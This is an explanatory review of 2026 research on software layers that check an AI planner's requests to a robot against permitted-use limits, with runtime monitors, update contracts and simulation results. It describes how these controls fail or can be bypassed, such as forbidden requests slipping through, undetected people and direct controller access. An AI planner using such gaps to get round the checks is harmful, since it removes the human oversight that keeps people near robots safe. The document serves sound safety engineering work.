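The limits of a robot's permitted use are written in a document, and a planner without access to that document can generate requests that fall outside them. A factory can train its staff to respect the limits, but a planner may issue hundreds of requests a day, so software has to check each one against the terms of the approval.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this comparison in a software layer between the planner and the robot. Every request has to pass through this layer, so a planner can't ignore it as it can the text of the Embodiment Profile.

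### What a capability package contains

Qin and colleagues wrap each skill in a capability package. The package includes a manifest, a short file that other software can read. Their example is a grasping skill:

| Field | Entry for the grasping skill |
|---|---|
| Interface | The object and the position of the gripper |
| Conditions before | Object visible, arm ready |
| Conditions after | Object secured |
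| Permissions | Handling objects |
| Risk | Medium |
| Recovery | Release the object and pull back |
| Environment | Simulation; real robot only with a guard |

The environment entry can restrict a skill to simulation, allow it on a real robot or require a person's approval. The recovery entry depends heavily on the judgment of whoever fills in the form, because releasing the object is reasonable for a sponge just above a bench but not for a pan held over someone's feet.

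Limits such as maximum load or speed go into the policy, a set of rules separate from this manifest. The policy can differ between a simulation, a real robot in a restricted area and a space shared with people. Developers can change it without changing the planner or the skill.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a mobile robot with an arm to fetch an object from a workspace it shares with people. The planner proposes four skills: driving there, locating the object, grasping it and carrying it back.

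The first step is admission, in which the layer looks up each skill and checks that developers have registered it for this environment and that the robot has the necessary permissions. The layer can then accept the request, reject it, postpone it or refer it to a person.

The policy check then examines details such as force, speed and destination. It can allow the request, deny it, refer it to a person or modify it. In this case it lets the robot drive and search as planned, but lowers the force and speed of the grasp because people are nearby. The planner doesn't have to write a new plan.

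While the arm moves, a monitor compares sensor readings with the policy. When someone walks up to the robot, the layer pauses the arm and refers the decision to a supervisor. The robot resumes once the person has left. If the object starts to slip, a recovery manager selects a routine that repositions it safely. In other cases the manager might allow a limited number of retries, return the robot to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. The audit record lists the original proposal, the reduced force, the pause and the recovery.

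Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing admission and the policy check. The proof is short because it assumes the robot accepts commands only from this layer. A maintenance laptop connected directly to the arm's controller would break that assumption. If the layer crashes, the robot halts by default, which may be the wrong response for a robot that is balancing or holding something heavy.

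### What the simulations measured

All the experiments used a simulated UR5e arm on a mobile base. Qin and colleagues compared six methods in 1,000 trials each. In half the trials, the planner requested an action it had no permission for, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the rest, a problem arose during a permitted action, such as too much force or a person coming close. Two of the methods imitate the published systems RoboGuard and AutoRT. AutoRT uses a language model to screen tasks against a written "constitution".

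| Method | Forbidden requests blocked | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe actions that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Imitation of AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Imitation of RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
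| Full layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The comparison with RoboGuard is weak evidence about RoboGuard itself, because it tested an imitation. The imitation applies the layer's own rules twice, with tighter limits the second time, and it detects nothing during execution because it has no monitor.

The full layer let 17 of 507 forbidden requests through and blocked no permitted ones. At that rate, a planner that made ten forbidden requests a day would get about one through every three days. The layer will probably block some permitted requests outside the simulation, where the line between permitted and forbidden was unusually clear, as Qin and colleagues point out. Admission and the policy check caught different requests. In a separate set of runs, the share blocked fell from 97.2% to 50.9% without admission and to 56.7% without the policy check.

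The 61.3% detection rate is weaker evidence because the researchers chose in advance the probability that the simulated monitor would notice each violation. They set it to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the four environments, an average of 0.6, so the result mostly reproduces their settings and doesn't show how well a real sensor would do. With a higher setting, the monitor caught as many as 96.4% of violations, but the researchers did not report how many false alarms that setting would cause.

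The monitor detected a person coming close only 24.8% of the time, because it checked for people only in the environment meant to be shared with them. This is a serious gap for a robot that works behind a fence, though Qin and colleagues treat it as a matter of calibration. Such a robot is approved on the assumption that nobody is inside the fence, and the monitor would not detect anyone who got in.

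In another test, the layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked a supervisor's approval. The approvals were random, so the test shows that the robot waits for an answer but doesn't measure how well supervisors judge requests.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The checks before execution took less than a millionth of a second in nearly all cases, and sending messages between programs on a real robot might add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call. But the method can only check calls to separate skills. If a planner calls a VLA to grasp a cup, the layer can check that call but not the individual movements, which need a filter like those X-Safe and AEGIS provide.

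### Catching an incompatible update

A correct package can become wrong when developers update the skill inside it. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grasping skill whose second version takes the same inputs as the first but needs a graphics processor. After a failed grasp, the new version tries a different hand position, whereas the old one repeated the same grasp with more force. A check of data formats would not detect these changes, but the robot might lack the processor, or another program might still expect the old response to a failure.

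ECM stands for embodied capability module, the group's name for a packaged skill. Its contract has six parts:

- **Signature:** the data the skill takes and produces, with units and the point from which it measures positions.
- **Behaviour:** what must be true before, during and after the action.
- **Resources:** the sensors, motors and computing power it needs, and anything it cannot share.
- **Permissions:** where it may go, how close it may come to people and how much force it may use.
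- **Recovery:** how it can fail and what it does then.
- **Version:** what has changed, and which other software it works with.

Before an update runs, a program compares the old and new contracts and checks them against the robot and every skill that depends on the old version. It can accept the update, accept it with conditions, reject it or require a review. A new permission always requires fresh approval. For the grasping skill, the program would confirm that the robot has a graphics processor and require new checks of every task that relied on the old way of retrying.

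Qin and colleagues tested the idea on bugs that other developers had documented. They wrote contracts from the published interfaces of the software involved and counted a success only if the checker flagged the combination and identified the right kind of problem. The checker succeeded on 10 of 32 bugs (31%) in the first version of ROS and 10 of 16 (63%) in its successor, ROS 2. Existing checks of data types, connection settings and version numbers found at most 6% and 19%, respectively.

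The 32 bugs came from a collection of 221. Such a checker could not have found most of the others, for example because the fault was within a single module. The checker raised no false alarm on 16 combinations from which the researchers had removed the conflict, but it wrongly flagged one of six real repaired versions. Since the researchers knew about the bugs when they wrote the contracts, they had an AI agent reconstruct the important entries without that knowledge. The resulting corrections lowered the ROS 2 result from 71% to 62%.

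They also reproduced three of the predicted failures in running software. In one, two programs sent speed commands to the same simulated TurtleBot3. The robot moved 0.37 to 0.77 metres in four seconds with one program in control, but at most 0.08 metres with both. In another, a mismatch between coordinate systems put a target point 1.3 metres from where it should have been.

The permissions part of the contract matters most for permitted use, but it is one of the least tested, because neither collection contained a suitable bug involving permissions. The resources and version parts produced the clearest gains over existing checks, while the checker caught none of the recovery problems. The prototype works only with ROS and assumes that every manifest is truthful. It can check whether two skills fit together, but not whether either works correctly.

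*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) adds tests of what an updated skill actually does. The tests check whether planners can still call the skill, whether existing policies still constrain it, whether its behaviour has become unsafe, and whether the robot can still stop safely or return to the old version. The new version moves from isolated tests to monitored use on the live system, and developers can reverse the update at every stage.

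### Refusing what the robot cannot finish

*DynaHarness* (2026) checks whether the robot can carry out a command. A vision-language model proposes a skill and names the objects involved. Twice a second, a faster program decides what the robot does with the proposal. It tries to work out the positions and other values the skill needs, and refuses the command if it can't or if a precondition fails.

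Each command also has a budget of time steps and a lease, a permission to act that can expire. The program does not start a skill that needs more steps than remain. For example, one set of simulated tasks allows 300 steps. Picking up and placing an object takes about 230 and turning a knob about 210, so a robot that has done the first has too few steps left for the second.

In one run, the planner instructed the robot to push a plate to the front of a stove. The program rejected the push at step 10 because the gripper was too narrow for it, and had the robot pick up the plate and carry it instead. The robot finished in 246 steps.

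A check of the speed limit, lease and budget runs 50 times a second under both programs. At the speed limit of 2 radians per second, a point 0.9 metres from the joint moves at 1.8 metres per second and travels 3.6 centimetres between checks. The check is software in a research system, not a safety function with a performance level.

*DynaHarness* succeeded in 75.2% of 800 simulated runs from new starting positions, compared with 17.5% for the VLA alone. Most of that gain came from skills its developers had programmed using geometry. In a separate comparison, removing seven of those skills lowered success from 74.0% to 16.6%. Keeping the skills but removing the system's ability to respond to failures, such as by switching to another skill, lowered success to 63.9%.

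The system also ran on a real UR7e arm, without a comparison system, and completed 31 of 40 trials across four tasks, such as stacking cups. The simulated runs took object positions directly from the simulator and used the benchmark's own signal to decide when a task was complete, so only the real trials tested the system with camera images. Both sets of results measure task completion, not how often the refusals prevented harm.

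### Four requests to one robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, distinguish between what a robot can do and what it may do. As an illustration, suppose that an assessor has accepted the evidence for a robot that carries loads of up to 10 kg in one fenced area, with gripper A and software version 3. The limits become a rule:

*Permitted* ⇔ (*m* + *u* ≤ 10 kg) ∧ (*place* ∈ *Area*) ∧ (*gripper* = A) ∧ (*version* = 3).

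Here *m* is the measured mass of the load and *u* is the largest likely error in that measurement. If *u* is 0.5 kg, the robot must refuse a load that measures 9.7 kg.

| Request | Check that decides | Result | Who could widen the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg inside the area | Admission and policy check | Allowed and monitored | No change needed |
| 8 kg with gripper B | Admission: required gripper | Rejected | Whoever assessed the installation |
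| 12 kg | Policy check: maximum load | Denied | The arm's manufacturer and whoever assessed the installation |
| 8 kg after an update to version 4 | Admission: approved version | Rejected until someone approves version 4 | The manufacturer and any assessor whose finding names version 3 |

The planner may have taken the load's mass of 8 kg from a product label, so the robot should weigh the box at the start of the lift. If the box weighs 11 kg, the monitor has to stop the lift and have the robot put it down.

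The layer rejects gripper B because nobody has accepted evidence for it, even though it may be just as strong as gripper A. The rule works only if the robot can identify its own gripper, for example from a chip in the connector. If a technician has to select the gripper in a menu and forgets, the robot will keep reporting gripper A.

The layer can't bring the 12 kg load within the limit by modifying the request, because slowing the arm down doesn't reduce the load. The planner could ask someone to divide the contents into two 6 kg boxes, and lifting each one would be a new request within the limit. A supervisor's approval should not be enough to allow the arm to lift all 12 kg at once. Supervisors can approve actions that the permission reserves for their judgement, but their approval is not evidence that the arm can stop in time with the heavier load.

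The request after the update is the hardest to refuse, because nothing visible has changed and the robot may do the job perfectly. DynaHarness would allow it if the skill's preconditions held and enough steps remained. The ECM checker might even find version 4 fully compatible with other software, but that wouldn't mean version 4 had been approved.

Developers' own tests can miss a problem too. *DynaHarness* improves its skills after failures, and one change, meant for placing things in a microwave, passed its first tests. In the next full evaluation, on five tasks that involved placing things on a stove, successful runs fell from 80 of 100 to 1. The developers reversed the change. For the robot in the example, it would be safest to keep version 3 running until someone has approved version 4, so that the update doesn't stop the work.

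Moving the robot to another fenced area would also break the rule. Digit's evaluation was similarly limited to one site. Any of these changes may also count as a substantial modification under EU law if a customer makes it without the manufacturer.

Neither the planner nor the person giving it instructions should be able to edit the permission. Qin and colleagues suggest that engineers write the policies, partly from standards such as ISO 10218, and refine them using audit records. Those records could justify tightening a limit automatically, but they can't justify loosening one as easily, because a robot that has never carried more than 10 kg has no record of what happens at 12 kg.

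### When the declared limits are wrong

A manifest can state a 10 kg limit even if nobody has tested the robot with that load. The layer would enforce this limit as strictly as one based on careful testing, and the audit record would show that the robot had stayed within it.

The robot may also be wrong about where it is. Suppose the fenced area measures 10 by 6 metres and the position estimate can be off by 0.3 metres. The software can allow for this by keeping the robot's reference point 0.3 metres farther from each edge, which reduces the usable area from 60 to about 51 square metres. That margin won't help if the robot starts up in a similar hall next door and loads the wrong map. A physical fence would still work, and so would a beacon that the robot has to detect before it can move.

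The rule also doesn't cover a hot load or an untrained person at the controls. Garikapti's *AGI Robotics Safety and Alignment Framework* proposes checking every command against the robot's operating conditions, current role, hardware and surroundings, and the user's level of authorisation. This could stop a robot approved as a warehouse mover from accepting work as a home carer, provided the robot has reliable information about its current role.

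These are all research proposals, and none amounts to certification. Qin and colleagues match the parts of their layer to articles of the EU's AI Act, for example the audit record to the duty to keep logs. But they assume that autonomous robots in general count as high-risk under the Act, and its rule for machinery is narrower than that. They also accept that compliance depends on the quality of the policies and on tests of the installed system.

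If a manufacturer relies on the run-time checking layer to prevent injuries, the layer may count as a safety function, as RoboGuard could. It may therefore be easier to leave limits such as speed and working area to a conventional safety controller.

### Connecting a package to an assessor's finding

The registry in *ECM Contracts* stores a certification status for each release. It also has a release level called "Certified", which requires a strict policy review and a traceable way to reverse the update. The robot cannot determine from either label what an outside assessor examined.

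A stronger link would connect each limit to a particular report. The entry "10 kg", for example, could refer to a test of the arm's stopping distance with 10 kg in gripper A. The package would also name the assessor, the site, the hardware and the finding's expiry date. It would identify the software by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files change. A version number is less reliable, because a developer can change the software and forget to update the number.

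The assessor would then sign the package digitally. Before accepting a request, the layer would check the signature, calculate the hash of the installed software and confirm that the assessor had not withdrawn the finding. If version 4 had a different hash, the robot would refuse to use it even if someone had labelled it version 3. Raising the limit to 12 kg would require a new signature, and the assessor could ask for the test results first.

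A signature would show who accepted the limits and that nobody had changed them since. It would not improve a poor test or show that the robot is in the approved area or fitted with gripper A, so the assessor would also have to examine the sensors that report the robot's location and gripper, and the path by which a refusal reaches the motors.
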